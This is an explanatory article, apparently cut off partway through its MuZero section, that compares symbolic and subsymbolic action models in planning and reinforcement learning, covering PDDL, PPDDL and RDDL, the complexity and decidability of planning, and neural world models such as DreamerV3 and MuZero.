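# Symbolic and subsymbolic models in planning and reinforcement learning: what each buys and what each costs

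## What is an action model, and what makes one symbolic or subsymbolic?

An action model describes which actions are possible in each state of the world and what each action changes. An agent can use one to plan, which means working out where a course of action leads before taking it. Engineers have two main ways of supplying such a model. They can write a symbolic model as rules about named objects, in program code or in a formal language such as PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). Or they can train a neural network on experience until it predicts what happens next. This second kind of model is subsymbolic because its knowledge is stored in the network's weights, which are numbers with no individual meaning assigned in advance.

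The terminology is unsettled. Many authors call an action model a "world model", but Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists other things that now go by that name, including video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu also uses "action model" for a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. The planning literature distinguishes the policy from the action model, which describes how the world responds to those actions.

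### The decision problem

Planning and reinforcement learning both address sequential decision problems, in which an agent makes a series of choices and each choice affects the situation it faces next. One formulation that suits both fields comes from Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares (2023), in *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making*, which the journal ACM Computing Surveys published in 2024. It has five parts:

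- a finite set of states S;
- a finite set of actions A, of which only some may be applicable in a given state;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a cost C(s, a, s′), greater than zero for every step outside the goal;
- a set G of goal states, which the agent cannot leave and where costs stop.

A solution is a policy that reaches G at the lowest expected cost. Write V\*(s) for that lowest cost starting from s. It is zero in a goal state, and everywhere else

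V\*(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · [C(s, a, s′) + V\*(s′)], summing over s′.

If every action has only one possible outcome and there is one initial state, a plan (a sequence of actions) can replace a policy. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe problems in terms of maximising rewards, often with later rewards discounted, but one can translate such problems into ones with costs and goals.

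The action model consists of the function T and the list of applicable actions. A planner starts with an action model and searches through its predictions, while a reinforcement learning agent tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts its policy. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes this difference as one between learners and solvers. A learner derives a function from data and then applies it. A solver needs no training and computes its output afresh from a model for each problem.

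Planning and reinforcement learning overlap heavily. Model-based reinforcement learning uses an action model inside a learning algorithm, while model-free reinforcement learning does not. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics, which means the agent can return to a state and try a different action from it. A robot lacks this access in the real world because, after dropping a glass, it cannot return to the state before the drop.

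### Three blocks and a gripper

Suppose blocks A and C stand on a table, B stands on A, and a gripper that can hold one block is empty. The goal is to have A on top of C. Planning researchers describe such a situation with atoms, facts about named objects that are true or false in a state. Six atoms are true at the start: ontable(A), ontable(C), on(B,A), clear(B), clear(C) and handempty. Any atom missing from the list is false. The goal is the atom on(A,C), and the shortest plan has four steps:

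1. Unstack B from A.
2. Put B down on the table.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on C.

Putting B on C at the second step would empty the gripper just as quickly, but it would cover the block needed for the goal. If each action has a cost of 1 and always works, V\* is 4 at the start and falls by one with each step. If the gripper sometimes dropped blocks, a fixed sequence would not be enough, and the agent would need a policy that also handles the states after a drop.

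Take the last step. A symbolic model holds it as an action schema, an action described with variables in place of objects:

```
stack(x, y)
  possible when:  holding(x), clear(y)
  makes true:     on(x, y), clear(x), handempty
  makes false:    holding(x), clear(y)
```

Replacing x with A and y with C gives the instantiated action stack(A,C). Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, give the rule for the next state as s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). The action removes the atoms it makes false, adds those it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged. Block B, now on the table, plays no part in the calculation. Four schemas (pick up, put down, stack, unstack) cover the whole domain for any number of blocks. With eight blocks, the same four schemas expand into 128 instantiated actions over nearly 700,000 reachable states.

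The same step can also be a function from one vector to another. Three blocks allow 16 atoms, so a string of 16 zeros and ones describes a state. In the order on (six pairs), ontable, clear, holding (three blocks each) and handempty, the step looks like this:

```
before   000000  011  011  100  0
after    010000  011  110  000  1
```

A neural model is a function with weights θ that takes the upper row and a code for the action and returns the lower row. The five entries that flip are the five atoms that the schema mentions. No single weight in θ represents the condition that C must be clear. If the network has learned that condition, training has usually spread it over many weights.

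Using numbers does not by itself make a model subsymbolic, since each of these 16 entries still has a name. The numbers in a camera image have no such names. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours consists of 12,288 numbers, and hardly any of them is informative by itself about whether C is clear. The network typically compresses the picture into a latent state, a vector that summarises the observations so far, and predicts the next latent state from that. Such a model is close to the original sense of "subsymbolic" in Paul Smolensky's 1988 article *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, which concerns systems whose numerical variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use for a task.

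The vector also has a fixed length. Adding a fourth block would require 25 entries, which a network built for 16 cannot accept. Geffner observed that this is harmless in chess or Go, where the board size never changes, but restrictive for arbitrary blocks-world problems. Networks that represent objects as nodes of a graph have since eased this restriction.

Some models are hard to classify as symbolic or subsymbolic. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) covers 84 designs for general cognitive systems, only 34 of which have a label from their own designers. Everyone counts logical rules as symbolic and neural networks as subsymbolic, but plain numeric data counts as symbolic in some designs and subsymbolic in others. One model can also contain both kinds of representation. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra,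 2026) uses a neural network for the dynamics but predicts rewards only through a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. A user can then define a new goal in terms of those properties without collecting new data.

### Given or learned is a separate question

Whether a model is symbolic is one matter, and where it came from is another. All four combinations exist:

| | Given | Learned |
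|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic** | A PDDL domain that an engineer wrote by hand | A PDDL domain that an algorithm inferred from traces |
| **Subsymbolic** | A hand-coded game simulator, used as a black box | A neural network trained to predict the next state |

A trace is a recorded sequence of actions, with or without the states in between. LOCM and SIFT, two algorithms in the upper right cell, need only the actions. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that trains on predictions from its own neural network, is in the lower right cell.

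A simulator is hard to classify. Its source code consists of discrete expressions with fixed meanings, so to its programmer it is as symbolic as anything in PDDL, but a planner that can only call the code cannot use those expressions. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) gives such a planner a list of the applicable actions in each state and a function Sim(s, a) that returns the next state, but no description of the actions themselves. Núñez-Molina and colleagues therefore classify all planning that needs only such a function as subsymbolic, however the function works internally. On that reading, the label depends on what the solver can use. For example, the software package *PDDLGym* (2020) wraps PDDL files as environments for reinforcement learning, so a planner can read the same model that a learner can only query as a black box.

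Chen and colleagues offer a finer scale with five levels of access. At the first level, the agent has a single unbroken run, and at the second, repeated episodes with resets. At the third, it can sample the outcome of any action in any state, as a simulator allows. At the fourth, it has the full table of outcome probabilities, and at the fifth, it also has a structured representation, such as a set of action schemas. Typical reinforcement learning is at the bottom of the scale and typical planning is at the top. An advantage is that the scale applies regardless of who or what produced the model.

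The table omits model-free learning because it has no action model. Q-learning, the classic example, estimates the total future cost or reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the best estimate. Trained on the three blocks, it would learn to unstack B first without ever predicting that A will then be clear.

A theorem complicates this picture somewhat. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that take a goal as input and succeed, on every sequence of up to n subgoals, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best achievable probability. In a finite, fully observed environment where every state is reachable from every other, the policy of such an agent determines each transition probability P to within

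√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and recording which one it pursues. A policy from model-free training can therefore contain the same information as a model, though the agent has no separate model to search with. The result applies only to agents that are competent at many multi-step goals, so it doesn't cover a Q-learner trained only to reach on(A,C). Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals one step away, its policy gives no useful information about the probabilities.

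### Comparisons that change two things at once

The most common comparison in this literature is between a planner with a hand-written PDDL domain and a deep reinforcement learning agent. The two differ in representation, in where their knowledge came from, and usually in whether they have a model at all, so a difference in their results cannot be attributed to any one of these. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) has a milder version of this problem. It compares six planning agents with a deep reinforcement learning agent on games with misleading rewards, using about 150 plays per game for each agent. The planners did slightly better on average, but, as the paper notes, they had the advantage of a running simulator of each game, which the learner lacked.

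AlphaZero and MuZero allow a cleaner comparison of given and learned models, because both count as subsymbolic. AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go at superhuman level, searches with the rules of the game as its model. Its successor MuZero learns a neural model instead and, as Núñez-Molina and colleagues report, matched AlphaZero's final playing strength on all three games. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026) compares neural networks with and without a model. On problems outside the training range, two networks that output plans directly, PlanGPT and Plansformer, failed entirely, and a third reached 13 percent with heavy data augmentation. Networks that predict the next state generalised much better at a tenth to a hundredth of the size.

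In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) make the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of representation. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 100,000 eight-block traces of up to 50 actions to predict whether each action was possible. When tested on traces of up to 200 actions, a transformer of the original design got every prediction right on only 24 percent of them. The researchers then probed the same network on the short traces, reconstructed which atoms its outputs implied after each action, and turned the pattern into rules in STRIPS, the older formalism behind PDDL. A standard planner using those rules solved every test problem.

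So the same training produced weights that failed on long sequences and rules that worked on them. This is decent evidence for symbols, but judging traces is a different test from solving planning problems, and people had supplied the vocabulary by including special actions in the training data that named every atom. Another result in the paper points the other way. A transformer with STRIPS structure built in was harder to train than a plainer one with a modified attention mechanism. In the same eight-block setting, the rules from the structured network solved 53 percent of planning problems on average, against 100 percent for the plainer one.

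### The 2024 verdict, taken as a hypothesis

Núñez-Molina and colleagues end their review by judging methods on five criteria, from the standpoint of a user who just wants a task solved. They apply these criteria twice, once to compare representations and once to compare methods that compute a solution from a model with methods that learn a solution from data without a model.

| Criterion | What it covers | Better representation | Better with or without a model |
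|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | The range of problems a method can handle, including chance and hidden information | Subsymbolic | Without |
| Ease of use | How little human effort a new task takes | Subsymbolic | Without |
| Efficiency | Time and memory in planning, amount of data in reinforcement learning | Symbolic | With |
| Interpretability | Whether people can understand the method, its solution and its reasons | Symbolic | With |
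| Generalisability | Whether a solution carries over to similar tasks | Symbolic | With |

The last two columns agree in every row, so a study comparing a PDDL planner with a model-free network could not show whether symbols or models were responsible for the difference. The review supports its verdict with examples rather than measurements, and some of the examples support one column better than the other. Its evidence on data is that model-based reinforcement learning needs less of it than model-free, which is evidence about having a model and little evidence about symbols. The separate argument for symbolic efficiency is that planners can derive heuristics, estimates of the remaining distance to the goal, from a written description. This saves search time rather than data, though the review puts both under the same heading.

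The review gives two examples of symbols helping generalisation, but one is a neural network designed to reason about relations between objects, which the review itself classes as mostly subsymbolic. Perhaps structure in terms of objects helps, whether the model is symbolic or subsymbolic. The argument about applicability is partly historical, because symbolic planning has concentrated on problems without chance or hidden information, and its tools for other problems are less developed as a result.

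Interpretability looks like the safest of the five, but even it depends on where the model comes from. The structured transformer of Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner learned a version of stack whose preconditions are clear(B) and two atoms labelled p80 and p99, for which the researchers had no translation. Ease of use also depends on the model's source. Much of the effort that the review attributes to symbolic methods goes into writing a model by hand. A hand-coded simulator takes such effort too, while a PDDL domain learned from traces avoids a good part of it.

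## What can be written in PDDL, PPDDL and RDDL?

When an engineer writes an action model by hand, the language limits what the model can contain. PDDL describes actions whose outcomes are certain. PPDDL, or Probabilistic PDDL, adds outcomes that depend on chance. RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, adds simultaneous actions, events that the agent does not cause, and hidden information. The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998 as a series of contests between planning programs, has used all three as official languages.

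### STRIPS and PDDL

PDDL grew out of STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. The name first referred to a planner and later to the notation for its inputs. In this notation, an action a is applicable in a state s when all its preconditions are among the true atoms, that is, when Pre(a) ⊆ s. The next state is s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), the rule already given for the blocks. Deletion comes first, so an atom in both Add(a) and Del(a) ends up true.

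A committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale University designed PDDL for the 1998 competition, so that different planners could work on identical problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, restricted the language to the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, its possible actions and their effects. They left out advice about which action to use for which goal, because every planner needs advice of a different kind. The action that takes one block off another looks like this:

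```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (handempty))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables. PDDL has no separate delete list, so an atom that becomes false appears in the effect with "not". This schema belongs to the domain, together with the list of predicates and the other three schemas. The objects, the initial state and the goal go into the instance:

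```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (ontable A) (ontable C) (on B A)
         (clear B) (clear C) (handempty))
  (:goal (on A C)))
```

Replacing ?x with B and ?y with A gives unstack(B,A). Its three preconditions, on(B,A), clear(B) and handempty, are all in the initial state, so the action is applicable. It deletes those three atoms and adds holding(B) and clear(A). The new state has five atoms: ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(C), holding(B) and clear(A). Picking up A first was not possible, because clear(A) was missing from the initial state.

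One domain can serve any number of instances, so a new arrangement of blocks needs only a new instance. The instance stays short because PDDL treats every unlisted atom as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. Twenty blocks allow 441 atoms, but when all twenty form a single tower, the engineer lists only the 22 that are true.

The drawback of this convention is that a fact left out by mistake counts as false. If the engineer forgets to list clear(C), the planner treats C as covered. Relations that hold in both directions need two entries. In the city map example in *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003), listing a road from Paris to Berlin does not let the car drive back. The 1998 version of PDDL had a flag, :open-world, that turned the convention off for a domain.

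Even the first version of PDDL went beyond STRIPS. It had types, quantifiers and conditional effects, so one action could move a briefcase together with whatever was inside it. Preconditions could contain "or", but effects could not.

### Numbers, time and later additions

STRIPS has no numbers, though an engineer can imitate small ones. In an example from Fox and Long, a car's fuel level is one of three objects, full, half and empty, and the atoms next(full, half) and next(half, empty) order them. Each drive lowers the level by one, so a car that starts in Paris with a full tank can reach Rome via Berlin with an empty one. This encoding would become clumsy with three hundred levels.

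The 1998 version of PDDL had a syntax for numbers, but neither of the first two competitions used it. PDDL2.1 set a standard syntax for the third competition, in 2002. It attaches numbers to objects through functions such as amount(jug) and capacity(jug), and actions can test and change the values. For example, emptying one jug into another requires the free space in the second to be at least the amount in the first. PDDL2.1 also introduced actions with durations and a metric for judging plans, such as total energy used.

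Numbers still cannot be arguments of an action. For example, an action fly(altitude) can take altitudes only from a finite list. Fox and Long gave the practical reason that many planners replace all the variables in the schemas with objects before they start searching, which is possible only if the number of instantiated actions is finite.

The International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers* page records what each version added:

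| Version | Competition | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL 1.2 | 1998 | The original language |
| PDDL 2.1 | 2002 | Numbers, actions with durations |
| PDDL 2.2 | 2004 | Derived predicates, facts that become true or false at set times |
| PDDL 3.0 | 2006 | Constraints on the whole course of a plan, preferences |
| PDDL 3.1 | 2008 | Functions whose values are objects |

A derived predicate is a fact that follows from other facts, such as above(A,C) from on(A,B) and on(B,C). The 1998 version of PDDL could express rules for deriving such facts, but the organisers dropped them for the 2000 competition, along with other features that nobody had used. A separate extension, PDDL+, describes processes that continue on their own once started, such as water flowing into a tank.

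### Chance in PPDDL

Håkan Younes and Michael Littman created PPDDL for the first probabilistic track of the competition, in 2004. Its main addition is an effect of the form (probabilistic p₁ e₁ … pₖ eₖ), in which effect eᵢ occurs with probability pᵢ. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the chance that nothing happens. Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, describe a version of the blocks world in which a block slips onto the table with probability 0.25 whenever the gripper moves it. With slips only during stacking, the schema becomes:

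```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (not (holding ?x)) (handempty) (clear ?x)
               (probabilistic
                 0.75 (and (on ?x ?y) (not (clear ?y)))
                 0.25 (ontable ?x))))
```

The four-step plan for the three blocks now succeeds with probability 0.75. A policy that picks A up again after every slip needs 4/3 attempts on average, at two steps each, so the expected cost V\* from the start rises from 4 to 2 + 8/3, or about 4.67.

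The initial state can be uncertain too. In one example from Younes and colleagues, a bomb is equally likely to be in either of two packages. Rewards accumulate in a special number that actions can raise or lower but preconditions cannot test, so a planner need not treat the running total as part of the state. Together these features define a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions under chance, which reinforcement learning also uses.

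### One expression per variable in RDDL

Scott Sanner designed RDDL in 2010 around variables instead of actions. A PDDL author writes down what each action changes. An RDDL author writes, for each state variable, an expression that gives its next value or the probabilities of its next values. A prime marks the next value. For the atom on, which is a true-or-false variable in RDDL, the expression could be:

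```
on'(?x, ?y) = if (stack(?x, ?y)) then true
              else if (unstack(?x, ?y)) then false
              else on(?x, ?y);
```

This structure comes from the dynamic Bayesian network, a graph with two copies of every variable, one for the current time step and one for the next. Each next-step variable has arrows coming from the variables that influence it, and a table or formula gives its probabilities for each combination of those variables' values. RDDL adds objects, so one expression with placeholders for objects, such as ?x, stands for as many nodes of the graph as the instance requires.

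The last line of the example is necessary because RDDL does not assume that facts persist, whereas a PDDL author can leave out everything an action does not change. Blocks are therefore more awkward to describe in RDDL, where the expression for clear has to mention all four actions because each covers or uncovers some block. Sanner (2018), in *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*, concedes that writing effects action by action is easier, but thinks the difficulty is deciding what happens when simultaneous actions have conflicting effects.

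Actions in RDDL are also variables, and several can take effect in the same step. Sanner's example is a building with six elevators that can each go up, go down or stay, which makes 3⁶ = 729 joint actions. The RDDL description defines the choices for each elevator instead of listing all 729 combinations. An instance can cap the number of simultaneous actions, and the domain can forbid particular combinations.

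RDDL needs no special construct for events outside the agent's control, because the expression for a variable's next value doesn't have to mention an action. In Sanner's wildfire domain, a cell of forest with k burning neighbours catches fire with probability 1/(1 + e^(4.5 − k)), unless the agent intervenes. This probability is about 1 percent with no burning neighbours and 38 percent with four.

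The reward is an arithmetic expression over states and actions and can include sums over objects. To model hidden information, the author declares observation variables with their own probability expressions. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, the reference for a Python package that simulates RDDL models, classifies a domain with such variables as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent must infer the state from what it observes. A traffic controller, for instance, might detect only the cars waiting at the stop line.

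### Twenty machines in both languages

Suppose a factory has twenty machines, and in each time step every running machine fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. In RDDL, one expression covers them all:

```
running'(?m) = if (running(?m)) then Bernoulli(0.9) else false;
```

Bernoulli(0.9) returns true with probability 0.9 and is drawn separately for each machine. Only the instance sets the number of objects to twenty, by listing them.

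In PPDDL only actions change the state, so the failures have to be part of an action's effect. Younes (2003), in *Extending PDDL to model stochastic decision processes*, had proposed a version with outside events, but PPDDL did not adopt them. An action that does nothing except let time pass would be:

```
(:action wait
  :parameters ()
  :effect (forall (?m - machine)
            (when (running ?m)
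              (probabilistic 0.1 (not (running ?m))))))
```

This is about as short as the RDDL version. An engineer who adds other actions must repeat the failure clause in each, which is tedious, but the text grows only in proportion to the number of action schemas.

The blow-up occurs when a program turns the separate effects into a single list of joint outcomes. Younes and Littman, in *PPDDL1.0* (2004), define the meaning of an action through exactly such a list, which they obtain by multiplying out the effects. For two running machines the result is:

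| Joint outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.01 |
| Only the first fails | 0.09 |
| Only the second fails | 0.09 |
| Neither fails | 0.81 |

Each further machine doubles the list, so twenty machines give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. A year later, Younes and colleagues described a translation that avoids this by turning the action into a dynamic Bayesian network, with one auxiliary variable for each probabilistic effect to record its outcome. The network for the factory then has 60 nodes, of which 20 are auxiliary variables, 20 represent the machines now and 20 represent them one step later.

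RDDL does not prevent the blow-up either. A planner that lists every possible successor of the state with all machines running will find 1,048,576 of them, whichever language the model is in. A complete table of transition probabilities for wait would have 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion. A planner that samples needs only twenty random draws to produce one successor. Some quantities can be calculated without listing or sampling successors. For example, the expected number of machines still running after one step is 20 × 0.9 = 18.

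Sanner partly overstates the case against PPDDL. He presents the wildfire domain as one that PPDDL cannot model, because fire spreads to each cell independently. But Younes and colleagues show that PPDDL, once objects have replaced all variables, can represent the same problems as dynamic Bayesian networks, and Sanner's own software translates RDDL models with only true-or-false variables into PPDDL of this kind. PPDDL does lack a short way to write some of these problems. Its probabilities are fixed numbers, so the wildfire formula would need a separate case for each number of burning neighbours.

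His objection about simultaneous actions is stronger. Suppose the factory can repair any set of machines in the same step. RDDL needs one more action variable and one more condition:

```
running'(?m) = if (repair(?m)) then true
               else if (running(?m)) then Bernoulli(0.9)
               else false;
reward = sum_{?m : machine} [running(?m) - 0.5 * repair(?m)];
```

The reward here is one point for each running machine, less half a point for each repair. There are also 2²⁰ combinations of actions. PPDDL has no notation for performing several actions at once, so a direct translation would need a separate action for every combination. Even with at most two repairs per step, it would need 211 actions. An engineer can avoid listing the combinations by having the agent mark machines for repair one at a time and then advance the clock with a separate action, but this makes plans longer.

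The order of the conditions in the RDDL expression also gives repair precedence if a machine is due to fail while being repaired. In PPDDL, an action that makes running(m) both true and false in the same outcome is invalid, so the modeler has to write conditions that rule this out.

### What the languages express badly or not at all

These descriptions are usually coarse, as their treatment of contact physics shows. The stack schema gives the positions of the blocks before and after the action but leaves out weights, shapes and friction. PPDDL can assign a slip a probability of 0.25 but cannot derive that number from the force of the grip. RDDL can describe more of the physics because its expressions can contain arithmetic on real numbers. Sanner's Mars rover, for example, moves by a chosen distance plus random noise that increases with the distance. Contact is harder to write than free motion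 because different equations apply when surfaces touch, slide or separate, and the modeler would have to specify the conditions for each case.

An RDDL author can use an external Python function for such a calculation. The planner then has access only to the function's inputs and outputs, so that part of the symbolic model is a black-box simulator.

All three languages have trouble with unforeseen objects, because the instance fixes the list of objects. If a robot opens a cupboard and finds a cup, no action can add the cup to the list. Engineers can declare spare objects and a predicate for whether each one is present, but they have to guess how many will be enough. Fox and Long considered functions that would pick out objects by description, such as "whatever is on top of A", but decided against them partly because the set of objects might then no longer be finite. PDDL 3.1 later allowed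 such functions but restricted their values to objects already in the instance.

A planner cannot take account of a fact that its domain has no way to express. The three-block domain has 16 atoms, none of which concerns glue. If C is glued to the table, the model's state is the same as if it were loose, and the planner will propose picking C up whenever that seems useful. Adding a predicate for glue is easy once someone notices that it is needed. A planner cannot add missing predicates to a finished domain, though an algorithm that learns a domain from traces may supply them.

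PDDL and PPDDL are more limited than RDDL in representing uncertainty about the current state. Standard PDDL planning assumes the agent knows every fact. PPDDL can assign probabilities to the initial state, but in the 2004 competition a server sent each planner the true current state before every action, so the state was always fully observable.

### What expressive power costs

Planning is hard in the worst case even without numbers or chance. For STRIPS without variables, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. With action schemas, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete, as Chen and colleagues note, and can require exponential memory. It becomes harder because schemas are compact. A predicate with k arguments stands for nᵏ atoms when there are n objects, so a short file can describe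 a very large problem. If the domain stays fixed and only the instance grows, k cannot increase, and the problem is again in PSPACE.

In all these cases the number of states is finite, so an exhaustive search eventually ends. This is no longer guaranteed when numeric variables are unbounded. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that numeric planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every instance whether a plan exists. A breadth-first search will still find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't.

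The proof needs only simple arithmetic. As Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) summarise it in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, actions that add constants to numbers and compare numbers with zero can imitate a simple counting machine, which can run any computer program. Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023) showed in *Planning over Integers* that two numeric variables and one other variable with finitely many values are enough.

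Their construction uses a famous puzzle, the Collatz problem. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. The question is whether repeating this always leads to 1. Gnad and colleagues carry out each step with actions that only add constants. Starting from x = 3 with a counter at 0, one such step goes as follows:

1. Subtract 2 from x and add 1 to the counter, so that x = 1 and the counter is 1. The remainder 1 shows that the number was odd.
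2. Select the rule for odd numbers and add 2, which makes x = 3.
3. Add 6 for each unit in the counter, which makes x = 9 and the counter 0.
4. Add 1, which makes x = 10, or 3 × 3 + 1.

If the goal is x = 1, a plan exists exactly when the sequence from the starting number reaches 1. John Conway proved in 1987 that for some rules of this type, no algorithm can decide which starting numbers reach 1, so no algorithm can decide whether the corresponding planning problems have a plan.

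The boundary between decidable and undecidable planning is close to this example. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that with two numeric variables and nothing else, planning is decidable when actions only add constants and conditions are linear. Their algorithm divides the plane of possible values into regions in which the same actions are available, then searches over whole arithmetic progressions of states at once. With three numeric variables, the problem is undecidable.

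Undecidability matters less in many practical problems because their quantities are bounded, as fuel is by the capacity of its tank. If every number has a limit and changes in fixed steps, the number of states is finite again. *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning* (2023) notes that such bounds restore decidability. Restricting how variables influence each other can also help. According to *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning*, one such restriction brings a simple form of numeric planning back into PSPACE. The more common difficulty is that a finite problem can still be far too large to solve.

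Planner developers have dealt with these difficulties by supporting only parts of the languages. Ghallab and colleagues expected this in 1998, so each PDDL domain declares the features it needs, which lets a planner reject a domain it cannot handle. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, an undated guide from the Australian National University, says that most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it. PDDL2.1 came in five levels of increasing power, and the 2002 competition used only the first three because planners were not ready for continuous change. Capable numeric planners have since been developed, and Gnad and colleagues cite examples from 2016 and 2021.

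Support for RDDL is also uneven. Sanner describes PROST, the planner that won the discrete competitions of 2011 and 2014, as unable to handle the intermediate variables used to break long expressions into steps. The GitHub page for his Java simulator lists a competition for continuous problems that organisers cancelled in 2015, and such problems did not feature in a competition until 2023. The 2023 competition's page, *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track*, describes pyRDDLGym as fully compatible with Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. pyRDDLGym thus makes RDDL problems available through Gym, as PDDLGym does for PDDL problems.

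## How does a neural network store and use a model of the world?

The weights of a neural action model hold what it has learned about how the world behaves, and they usually stay fixed while the agent acts. The latent state describes the current situation and changes at every step. The weights correspond roughly to a PDDL domain, and the latent state to the list of atoms that are currently true. Most such models have an encoder, which turns an observation into a latent state, and a dynamics network, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

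The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. What the latent state comes to contain depends largely on which outputs the loss covers. Three designs differ on this point:

| Design | Example | What the loss covers | How the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | DreamerV3 | The observation, the reward, the next latent state | With a policy trained on rollouts |
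| Value prediction | MuZero | Reward, value and policy | By tree search |
| Latent prediction | LeWorldModel | The representation of the next observation | By optimising a sequence of actions |

*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) traces the idea of learning behaviour from a model's predictions to Richard Sutton's Dyna of 1991, which used tables. It credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with extending the idea to simple visual environments in 2018.

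### Reconstructing the observation

DreamerV3 uses a recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe as six connected networks. Its latent state has two parts. The vector h carries memory from one step to the next, and the code z represents what the current image adds. Suppose a camera films the gripper as it lowers block A onto block C. At each time step t, the model does the following:

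1. The sequence model computes h_t from h_{t−1}, z_{t−1} and the last action.
2. The dynamics predictor outputs probabilities for z_t from h_t alone, without the new image.
3. The encoder outputs probabilities for z_t from h_t and the new image x_t, and the model draws z_t from them.
4. The decoder redraws the image from h_t and z_t. Two further networks predict the reward r_t and whether the episode continues, c_t.

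The code z_t is a list of categories, so it is discrete. It is still subsymbolic, because nobody has assigned a meaning to any of the categories.

The loss has three terms:

```
L      = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = − ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)
L_dyn  = max(1, KL[encoder's probabilities ‖ predictor's probabilities])
L_rep  = the same quantity as L_dyn
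```

L_pred is small when the model gives high probability to the actual image, reward and continuation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. L_dyn and L_rep have the same value but adjust different networks. L_dyn trains the predictor of step 2 to match the output of the encoder of step 3, while L_rep, at a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The floor of 1 stops both terms from affecting training once the two distributions are close. Without it, training could settle on codes that are trivial to predict because they contain almost no information about the image.

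*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to run such a model. When observations are available, the model draws z_t from the encoder. When they aren't, it draws z_t from the dynamics predictor, and repeating this produces a rollout made entirely of latent states.

DreamerV3 trains on these rollouts using two networks. An actor network supplies the policy, and a critic network estimates the total future reward from a latent state. Starting from states in the agent's recorded experience, the actor chooses actions and the model predicts their consequences for 16 steps. The return for each step is the predicted reward plus a discounted blend of the critic's estimate and the next step's return, so the critic accounts for everything beyond the sixteenth step. Training makes an action more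 likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate. In the real environment, the agent encodes what it observes and samples an action from the actor without looking ahead.

The same kind of model can be used with different methods. PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, had a model like Dreamer's but used it to search for action sequences at every decision.

One drawback of reconstruction, described in *MuDreamer* (2024), is that the latent state has to carry all the information in the observation, whether or not it matters to the task. Reconstruction can also lose important details. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, a three-by-three-pixel object covers about 0.2 percent of the area, so omitting it barely changes the loss. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) found that diamonds and arrows were missing from DreamerV3's reconstructions of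 Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. Their model, EMERALD, keeps the latent state as a four-by-four grid instead of one vector. It scored 58.1 percent on Crafter and was the first to beat human experts within 10 million steps.

### Predicting only reward, value and policy

MuZero has no decoder. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

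- The representation function h turns past observations into a latent state s⁰.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value, the expected total of future rewards.

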